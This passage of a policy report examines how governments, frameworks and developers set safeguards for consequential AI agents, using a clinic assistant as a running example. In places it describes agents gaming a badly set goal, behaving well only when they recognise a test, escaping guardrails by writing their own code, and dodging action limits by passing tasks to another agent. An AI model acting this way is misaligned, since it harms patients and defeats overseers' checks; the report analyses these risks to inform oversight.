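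The paper describes the principles inherited from security engineering as the most mature, because developers already have compatible tools for them. It describes multi-agent systems and the third-party tools and components that agents use as the least mature areas. It doesn't score each principle individually.

The paper's method is better at finding agreement than disagreement. One of the paper's stated goals was "demonstrating framework alignment", and it doesn't specify how many sources a principle needs or count the sources that leave it out. It also treats documents with very different legal force as if they were alike. For example, it describes Singapore's voluntary framework as "mandating" checks after deployment. It also cites the EU AI Act's transparency article in support of giving agents identities, but that article is about telling deployers how a high-risk system works. The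 paper calls its findings exploratory and describes convergence on agents as thinner than in older areas of AI risk.

### What the ten principles leave out

The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to minimise missed appointments, and the assistant learns to give the latest slots to chronically ill patients, who cancel most often. It stays within its permissions, logs every booking and stops when told to, so it could satisfy most of the ten principles while the sickest patients wait longest. A doctor might notice the pattern, but only by comparing many bookings.

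The writers also acknowledge that an agent can satisfy all ten principles and still harm people who have no part in its operation, such as the passengers of a bus driver who gets the wrong medicine, and they call for more research on this. The legibility principle does include explanations for outsiders affected by a decision, but none of the ten principles gives people a right to appeal, or to be paid while an appeal is pending. The omission is understandable because the list starts mainly from security hazards, but it makes the list incomplete as a baseline for consequential agents.

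### How 24 countries compare

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared national rules more systematically. They led the study for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It covers 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and rates each country on 22 indicators from S (the highest) to D. One indicator concerns agents:

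| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official document specifically on agents; limits on their identity, permissions or tools; human oversight of high-risk actions; published logs or descriptions of traceability from domestic organisations; and regulatory action on a particular agent product |
| A | The document, either the limits or the oversight, and the regulatory action |
| B | The document |
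| C | Human oversight, a legal division of responsibility, or published traceability |
| D | Less than that |

About a third of the countries reached S or A, which the study treats as having "relatively stable arrangements". Only about a fifth had such arrangements for controls on deployment, such as licensing, required safeguards and powers to suspend a system. About a quarter had them for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and others, and about a quarter for reporting incidents. About two-thirds had them for setting and updating standards, which governments have evidently found easier than controlling deployment.

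Even the result for agents probably overstates how well people are protected. A country could reach tier A with voluntary guidance and a published warning about one product, such as OpenClaw, because these count as an official document and regulatory action. The indicator's title mentions the allocation of responsibility, but a country can reach even tier S without a law that allocates any. Conversely, a country that relies on the EU AI Act, which creates binding duties, could end up in tier C if it has no document specifically on agents.

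The study can understate what governments do when they publish little, because it records a "no" whenever the researchers found no evidence. Qiao and colleagues warn that a "no" doesn't prove an arrangement is absent, and they don't combine the ratings into a ranking. That is sensible, since the ratings are more useful for seeing which arrangements are rare than for deciding which country is safest.

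### Where the line falls

All five frameworks call for people to stay in control, but they differ on whether the clinic's assistant may change a dose without a doctor's approval. The Five Eyes guidance most likely means that the assistant should be kept away from doses for now. Singapore suggests requiring approval but leaves the choice to the clinic. The American, EU and Chinese documents don't settle whether a doctor must approve each dose.

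The companion report doesn't settle such questions either. Five of its ten principles (validated deployment, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight) leave deployers to set the criteria or thresholds for their own circumstances. This makes sense because an error rate that is tolerable for appointment reminders would be disastrous for prescriptions. But two clinics could then use the same assistant for the same task, accept very different error rates, and both claim to follow the consensus.

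Some individual products have numerical thresholds. Utah requires 95% agreement with doctors before Nolla's acne prescriber can move to the next stage. A developer at IBM, interviewed for a study discussed below, set a minimum of 80% for an IT agent, because below that it would be "actively harming your system". Neither figure is a general standard, and neither would be acceptable for blood thinners if the remaining errors were dangerous. A common threshold would have to specify the task, the kind of error and how to measure it, as well as a percentage.

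### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, selecting widely used or commercially important products that could plan, use tools and act with limited supervision. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 were platforms for business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent.

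A review of 30 AI agents found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety, or 56%. Across all 1,350 entries, the share was 17%, so developers were much more open about other matters, such as what their products can do. Only four of the agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

Browser agents had the least human involvement. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page puts them at levels 4 and 5 of a five-level scale of autonomy, with little opportunity for users to intervene while they work. At level 4 the user mainly approves actions, and at level 5 the user only observes. Business agents are mostly at levels 1 and 2 while a company is designing them, but reach levels 3 to 5 in use. A company that evaluates its agent only at the design stage may therefore be testing it under much closer supervision than it will have in use.

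A lack of disclosure doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test how the agents behave, so they couldn't distinguish a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing from one that doesn't test. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. About 23% responded in some way, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a description of safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". That is a fair description of disclosure. For a clinic choosing a product, unpublished tests have a similar practical effect to no tests, because it can't rely on results it can't see.

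The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it can't show whether companies that sell prescribing or hiring agents disclose more. Its figures are almost a year old, and some of the 30 companies may have published evaluations since the figures were collected. The AI Agent Index website still listed the 2025 edition as current in June 2026, and no later edition appears to have followed.

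### What 35 developers did about risk

Interviews can reveal safeguards that companies don't publish. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. Every developer chose one risk that their team had tried to reduce, then described its causes, its consequences and the measures against both. The measures included:

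| Measure | Developers out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on whether the agent acted correctly | 14 |
| Traces, notices or explanations for users | 13 |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 |
| Access control | 9 |
| Limits on tools | 8 |
| Human approval or revision of actions | 7 |

Official guidance gives human approval a prominent place, but these developers more often turned first to making the agent follow a fixed path. The 28 of 35 products not counted as using human approval may still have had it, because each developer was discussing measures against a single risk. For a consequential agent, a fixed path may well be the better choice, since it doesn't depend on a person who may tire of checking.

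But such measures make an agent less useful. One developer replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow to make its behaviour more predictable. Another said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twelve developers described a trade-off between safeguards and performance. This trade-off helps explain why a company might agree with least privilege in general and still give its own agent broad access.

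The most common obstacle was engineering work, which 22 developers mentioned. Safeguards add parts to an already complicated system, and someone has to maintain them as new attacks appear. Seventeen worried that the safeguards were inconsistent, often because they relied on another AI model. Fifteen saw some risks as another team's or outside their responsibility. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and considered regulation someone else's concern. Thirteen said mature controls didn't exist yet, ten said they had no good way to assess the risks, and nine said they had put off safeguards for lack of time.

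Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance, loss of users or legal trouble, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. This is a problem for the people these safeguards are mainly meant to protect, because a patient or job applicant who isn't the customer has little influence on whether the product sells.

All 35 participants worked for IBM, and the researchers chose people who had experience reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. IBM had an AI ethics board and internal governance tools, yet one developer described having "zero resources available" for learning about the risks of agents. The companion report cites AGENTSAFE, which it attributes to IBM, under four of its ten principles. Some of the interviews may have taken place before AGENTSAFE came out, but the contrast suggests that a company's published framework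 may not describe what its product teams do.

### Independent judgement or shared sources

The published documents are only partly independent of one another, so the fact that they agree is stronger evidence than a single opinion but weaker than the same conclusion reached by separate studies. There are several reasons to discount their agreement.

Part of the companion report's evidence is circular. The report uses the Five Eyes guidance to compile its list of hazards, then cites the same guidance as evidence of agreement on multi-agent stability. It does the same with the Chinese research report and the OWASP list. Singapore's IMDA also helped coordinate the writing, and its framework or its OpenClaw advice is among the official sources for six of the ten principles. This isn't improper, but these citations don't independently confirm IMDA's views.

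The comparison of 24 countries also counts some judgements more than once. It counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy. The Five Eyes guidance could serve as the required document on agents for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, a sixth of the sample.

These documents also share many contributors. At least five contributors to the World Internet Conference study also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and a senior author of the AI Agent Index. The companion report cites the index and describes the growth of agents in nearly the same words. Overlap is inevitable among experts in a small field, and they may be right, but a claim that appears in both the report and the index counts as only one piece of evidence.

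The safeguards companies build are better evidence than the ones they write about, because building costs money. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek are competitors, and all three have built closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. The companies may have learned from each other, but they would be unlikely to keep paying for a safeguard they thought useless. Least privilege, the principle behind these limits, also has a long record in ordinary computer security, so support for it doesn't come only from recent documents about agents. Newer principles, such as multi-agent stability, have no comparable record.

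Governments could judge safeguards more independently if they had their own records of failures by AI agents. A regulator that had examined 500 failures by medical agents could determine which safeguards would have prevented them, and might well disagree with its neighbours. But only about a quarter of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The others can base their advice on little besides research, company documents and one another's guidance.

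## The dispute over one common minimum

Official frameworks agree more on principles than on thresholds, so the clinic's assistant would face voluntary advice in Singapore and probably binding duties in Germany from August 2028. Some people want one binding minimum for all sectors and countries instead. Others would leave the minimum to sector regulators and courts, limit agents' autonomy, or let companies adopt agents quickly under voluntary standards.

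These views can overlap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests that the UK may need a combination of targeted rules, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### One binding minimum

On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. It wants the members to agree on four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

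- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

One argument for a common minimum is that a clinic, a bank and a benefits agency can all run agents on the same model, so one fault can reach all three even though each has a different regulator. Most of the leading models also come from American and Chinese companies, which the parliamentary committee describes as outside the UK's legal reach. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that relying on cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents,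 or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as intended. If so, a developer's assurance isn't enough, and someone else has to check the model.

Another argument for a common minimum is that a company that spends heavily on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes legally binding standards in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), so that companies compete to meet them in a "race to the top". To avoid overregulation, the institute would make the standards stricter for systems that combine more autonomy, generality and intelligence.

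The EU's AI Act already sets a binding minimum on paper, and the EU's official advisers want to defend it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026 by the European Commission's ethics group and its chief scientific advisors, recommends enforcing the Act effectively despite "external pressures". Lower-risk uses could move faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, oversight and safeguards. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. The Commission considers such a joint statement unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

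Getting the biggest AI powers to agree will be difficult. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the US and China to take part. Less than two weeks before Burnham's announcement, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Countries may therefore have to choose between an agreement that requires very little and one without the US, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

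The British proposal also falls short of a binding minimum for agents. Burnham's office doesn't say that the compact would be binding, and the proposal focuses more on the developers of advanced models than on the organisations that deploy agents. The clinic couldn't use the four guardrails to decide whether its assistant may change a dose.

Supporters can reply that a partial agreement is still worth having. The EU applies its AI law to foreign companies that sell there, without needing their governments' consent, and other large markets could require incident reports and outside testing in the same way. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which should make it clearer how much Britain is asking for.

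### Sector regulators and courts

The main attraction of leaving the minimum to existing regulators is their expertise. A medicines regulator knows which doses are dangerous, and a bank supervisor knows how thieves redirect payments. Courts would compensate people whom the regulators fail to protect. In *Governing AI Agents*, CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, expects existing regulation to address many of the new risks, but expects others to need coordinated action. Just Security, a website on law and security, similarly proposes basing global governance of agents on international law that isn't specific to AI. Partnership on AI lists what that law already requires of governments, including respect for other states' sovereignty and for human rights.

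Another advantage of liability law is that a court only has to establish what happened, while a regulator has to foresee how an agent might fail. A vendor that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent even those that no rule mentions.

But this incentive works only if injured people usually win. Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor €50,000 a year and prevents €200,000 of harm to patients. The safeguard is worth buying, but a vendor that considers only its own costs will buy it only if the vendor would otherwise pay for more than a quarter of the harm. If victims recover just a tenth, because most never notice the error or can't prove it, the safeguard saves the vendor only €20,000 in compensation, so the vendor won't buy it.

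Many victims probably recover little. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It called the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. It also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm. The EU proposed an AI liability directive but abandoned it in early 2025. Even good courts are slow, and Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* argues that occasional enforcement after the event can't keep up with machines that decide faster than people can check.

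Defenders of sector rules can answer that these are faults in particular laws. A parliament does not need one minimum for every field to stop developers from passing on liability. Sector regulators can also act in advance, as Utah does when it approves each new stage of Nolla's prescribing pilot. This answer is good where a strong regulator exists, but less convincing for the haulage firm's payroll agent in Singapore, which no sector regulator supervises, or for an office assistant that handles job applications, invoices and customer complaints.

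### Limits on autonomy

One could also regulate how much an agent may do without people, whatever field it works in. The best-known argument for an outright limit comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, who work at the AI company Hugging Face. They distinguish five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The clinic examples here are only illustrations:

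| Level | What the model controls | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a blood test |
| Router | Which fixed path the program follows | Sends a message to the nurse or the receptionist |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Looks up a patient's last appointment |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Checks results, orders a repeat test and books a visit |
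| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs itself | Writes its own program to reorganise the records |

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and grouped the benefits and risks under 14 values. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they conclude that the risk grows with autonomy.

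Their main argument concerns the step from the fourth level to the fifth. Up to the fourth, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it can create processes that its developers never foresaw and that their guardrails don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

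They also respond to people who want fully autonomous AI because it might help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They argue that if anyone builds AI with such general abilities, people should still keep some control over it. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That claim is stronger than their analysis supports, since they also expect more autonomy to make agents more helpful and, if the agents are accurate, more efficient. A better-supported claim would be that people can get most of these benefits from agents that remain under some control.

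The definition of full autonomy causes a more practical problem. Programming agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, and the table would put them at the top level. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a closed environment. This narrower definition is easier to defend, but it makes the proposal much less radical, because the proposal would then mostly require developers to build limits an agent can't escape.

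A ban on the top level would also do little for most people in this report's cases. An agent that chooses between "suspend the benefit" and "don't suspend" is only a router, the second-lowest level, yet it can take away someone's income. Mitchell and colleagues would agree, since they also call for reliable override systems and clear boundaries for less autonomous agents. Those safeguards belong in a minimum alongside the ban, and they matter more than the ban for consequential agents.

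Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a sliding limit instead of a ban. The proposal responds to rules that measure danger by the computation used to train a model. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

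Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. Its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. But an agent can also become more capable by computing for longer while it works on a task, so a smaller model below the threshold could plan better than a larger one above it.

Osogami would count actions instead. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row without a person if experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, so regulators could extend the limit gradually. They wouldn't have to observe all the effects of the agent's actions, which are harder to record than the actions themselves. They also wouldn't have to rely entirely on tests, in which an agent might behave well only because it recognises the test.

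This makes some sense for the catastrophes Osogami is concerned with, which build up over long plans. It suits medicine and payroll badly because it assumes that developers can easily identify and exclude any single harmful action. A single wrong dose or faulty pension file can do grave harm. Actions are also hard to count. Osogami rejects limits on computation during use partly because agents can share work and it is unclear where one run ends. The simplest limit on actions has the same problem, since an agent could pass its task to a second agent just before reaching the limit.

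Supporters could reply that task length should be one trigger among several. A prescribing agent would need approval for every risky dose, however short the task, and a check after a certain number of routine actions. That would be sensible, but a length limit would then supplement a minimum based on consequences rather than replace it.

### Voluntary standards and fast adoption

The case for voluntary standards is that organisations need guidance they can use now, before this debate is settled. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (November 2025) reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, while most organisations were unsure how to govern them. Practitioners can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as it fails, whereas a legislature may need years to change a law. Panellists in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus* supported voluntary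 standards developed from the bottom up by consensus.

The most detailed example is the playbook in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting company Capgemini. Its central idea is to separate what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. An organisation sets out the permissions in a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. The authorisation lists which actions the agent may take freely, which need a check and which it may never take. It also records how the system enforces these limits, what evidence supports the release, who is responsible, and when they must review the decision.

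The clinic would need one authorisation for booking and another for prescribing, even if the same agent did both. It would start with a project that takes weeks rather than years and in which errors are minor and reversible. Before giving the agent more power, the clinic would have to meet thresholds set in advance and obtain new signatures.

Some of these rules are stricter than one might expect from a guide to adoption. For example, an agent that acts at another agent's request has only the permissions that both of them hold. If the booking agent asks the prescribing agent to change a dose, the request fails because the booking agent isn't permitted to change doses. This would block the route the attacker used in the Five Eyes' procurement example. The World Economic Forum also says that another AI system should never be the only check on a critical limit.

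The playbook's weakness is that the two people who sign, the deployment owner and the risk owner, both work for the organisation that wants to use the agent. That organisation also decides how to settle any disagreement between them. A careful clinic will probably follow the playbook well, but a careless one, whose patients most need minimum safeguards, can ignore it.

Voluntary and binding standards can work together. The World Economic Forum's playbook doesn't depend on a binding minimum, but it is compatible with one. Its authorisation has a place for evidence that a company meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules, and a court or regulator could later use the authorisation to establish who approved what.

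The US administration goes further and opposes robust regulation as such, arguing that heavy rules would slow American companies and let China get ahead. But it accepts some safeguards. Earlier in November 2026, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" if they don't leave the US far behind, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). The administration also imposes minimum practices on its own agencies through M-25-21. It evidently accepts that a minimum can be useful when the government deploys AI, so it needs to explain why a private insurer that uses AI to refuse treatment should be different. Competition with China is a better reason not to regulate developers than not to regulate the insurer.

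### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan don't fit neatly into any of these groups. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

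For consequential agents, resilience could include a pharmacist with the time to question a strange dose, or a benefits office that keeps paying during an appeal. These measures help whether or not the agent met a minimum standard, and also when a person makes the mistake. But a minimum is still needed, because a pharmacist who can catch five bad prescriptions a day will miss most of them if a faulty agent sends 500.

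The emphasis on institutions also suggests that a minimum should fund technical expertise outside the companies. Even a very strict law could achieve little if the regulator has only three engineers. Binding rules, sector regulation and voluntary standards all need competent people outside the companies, and this is one of the few practical conclusions their supporters could share.

### Whether anyone can foresee the consequences

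Much of the dispute depends on whether a developer or deployer can know in advance how a general-purpose agent will affect people. A list of risky uses assumes that they can. The World Economic Forum recommends agents for tasks where an organisation can define the goal but not every step towards it, so some steps will be unexpected. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) adds that many existing evaluation methods are poorly suited to agents because agents act over long periods and interact with their surroundings.

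Tests may also give the most reassuring results on the tasks that are easiest to test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

People can often know the outer limit of an agent's actions because they set its permissions. This is why limits on access appeal to people who disagree about nearly everything else. But limiting what an agent can do doesn't limit the harm to the same extent, as the bus driver's lost week of pay shows.

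A minimum should therefore limit access before release and then collect complaints, near misses and results from actual use, which can reveal effects that nobody foresaw. Neither forecasts of harm nor access is a sufficient basis on its own. The European advisers' proposal to learn from failures and near misses is more useful here than another list of uses.

### Floor or ceiling

Opponents of a common minimum fear that companies will do only what it requires. Suppose five clinics catch 20% of their agents' dangerous errors and five others catch 80%, so the average is 50%. A new law requires every clinic to catch at least 40%. If the weak clinics improve to 40% and the strong ones stay at 80%, the average rises to 60%. If the strong ones save money by dropping to 40%, the average falls to 40%. With the weak clinics at 40%, the law raises the average only if the strong ones still catch more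 than 60%.

A minimum protects patients of the weakest clinics better than before, even if average protection falls. That is a reasonable argument for having one, since patients often can't tell which kind of clinic they are in. But if the average falls, other patients are worse off overall, and lawmakers should try to avoid that.

A weak official minimum could also help a company defend itself after an avoidable accident, because American courts often judge whether a company was careful enough by comparing it with the customs and standards of its industry. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by stating that compliance is evidence of care but not a complete defence, and by allowing countries and sectors to require more.

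A mistake in a global minimum could also spread everywhere. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* prefers several centres of governance, because the others can carry on if one fails. Different rules also let governments compare results. If Utah's staged prescribing works better than another state's approach, both can learn from it, provided they measure the same things. This makes the case for a common way of reporting incidents stronger than the case for a common error limit.

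### The cost of delay

Each side accuses the other of causing delay. Supporters of fast adoption worry about delays to useful agents, which supporters of Utah's pilots argue could leave patients without treatment. Supporters of binding rules worry about delays to safeguards for agents already in use.

Suppose a medical agent prevents 30 serious harms a month and causes 10, so it prevents 20 on balance. A safeguard that takes six months to build would prevent 8 of those 10. A clinic that waits for the safeguard prevents 120 fewer harms on balance in those six months (6 × 20) than one that runs the agent without it, then 8 more each month. It needs another 15 months, or 21 in total, to catch up. Starting at once and adding the safeguard in month six is better than waiting or never adding it.

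The example favours early use only because the agent does more good than harm from the start. If it prevented 30 harms and caused 40, every month of waiting would help. The calculation also counts all harms equally, although one person may get a faster appointment while another dies. It also assumes that the vendor adds the safeguard in month six. Once an agent is profitable and popular, a vendor has less reason to hurry, so a regulator that permits early use should set a date when the agent must stop if it still lacks the safeguard.

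Governments face the same choice with laws. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 summit in Manchester is in November 2027, but Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timetable could shift. Waiting makes sense for rules that need American and Chinese cooperation, such as access to their unreleased models, but there is little reason to delay a rule that British employers must tell applicants when an agent has rejected them, because Parliament could pass that by itself.

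### Who can verify compliance

Someone has to check whether agents meet any minimum, and some safeguards are much easier to check than others. An outside tester can ask a clinic's agent to open a forbidden record and see whether the system refuses. It is much harder to establish how often the agent recommends a dangerous dose, or whether doctors really read its approval requests.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a certification system that could handle the easier checks. A certifier would verify claims about a particular agent, such as which tools it can use and how autonomously it may act, and link certificates for those claims to the agent's identifier. The certifier could later revoke the certificates. The World Economic Forum suggests a similar "agent passport" that other systems could read across borders. A pharmacy could then refuse an order from an agent that isn't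 certified to prescribe.

A certificate covering an agent's permissions doesn't establish that the agent has good judgement, and a pharmacy that assumes it does may check less carefully than before. Certificates also go out of date when the vendor replaces the underlying model. The World Economic Forum rightly wants each piece of evidence tied to one version of the system, which means somebody has to pay for new tests after every major change.

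If the vendor chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign testers and charge vendors a fee, but it would still need the legal power to access the system. The British committee lists the lack of access powers, of independent verification and of power to halt deployment as separate gaps, because filling one doesn't fill the others. For example, a tester who finds a dangerous fault can do little if nobody has the authority to stop the agent.

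Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this harder. The committee warns that they are difficult to control once released, so checking the original developer may reveal little about agents later built on them. Inspectors then have to check the deployers. They can visit a hospital or a bank, but they are unlikely to find every small firm that has given a free model access to its payroll.
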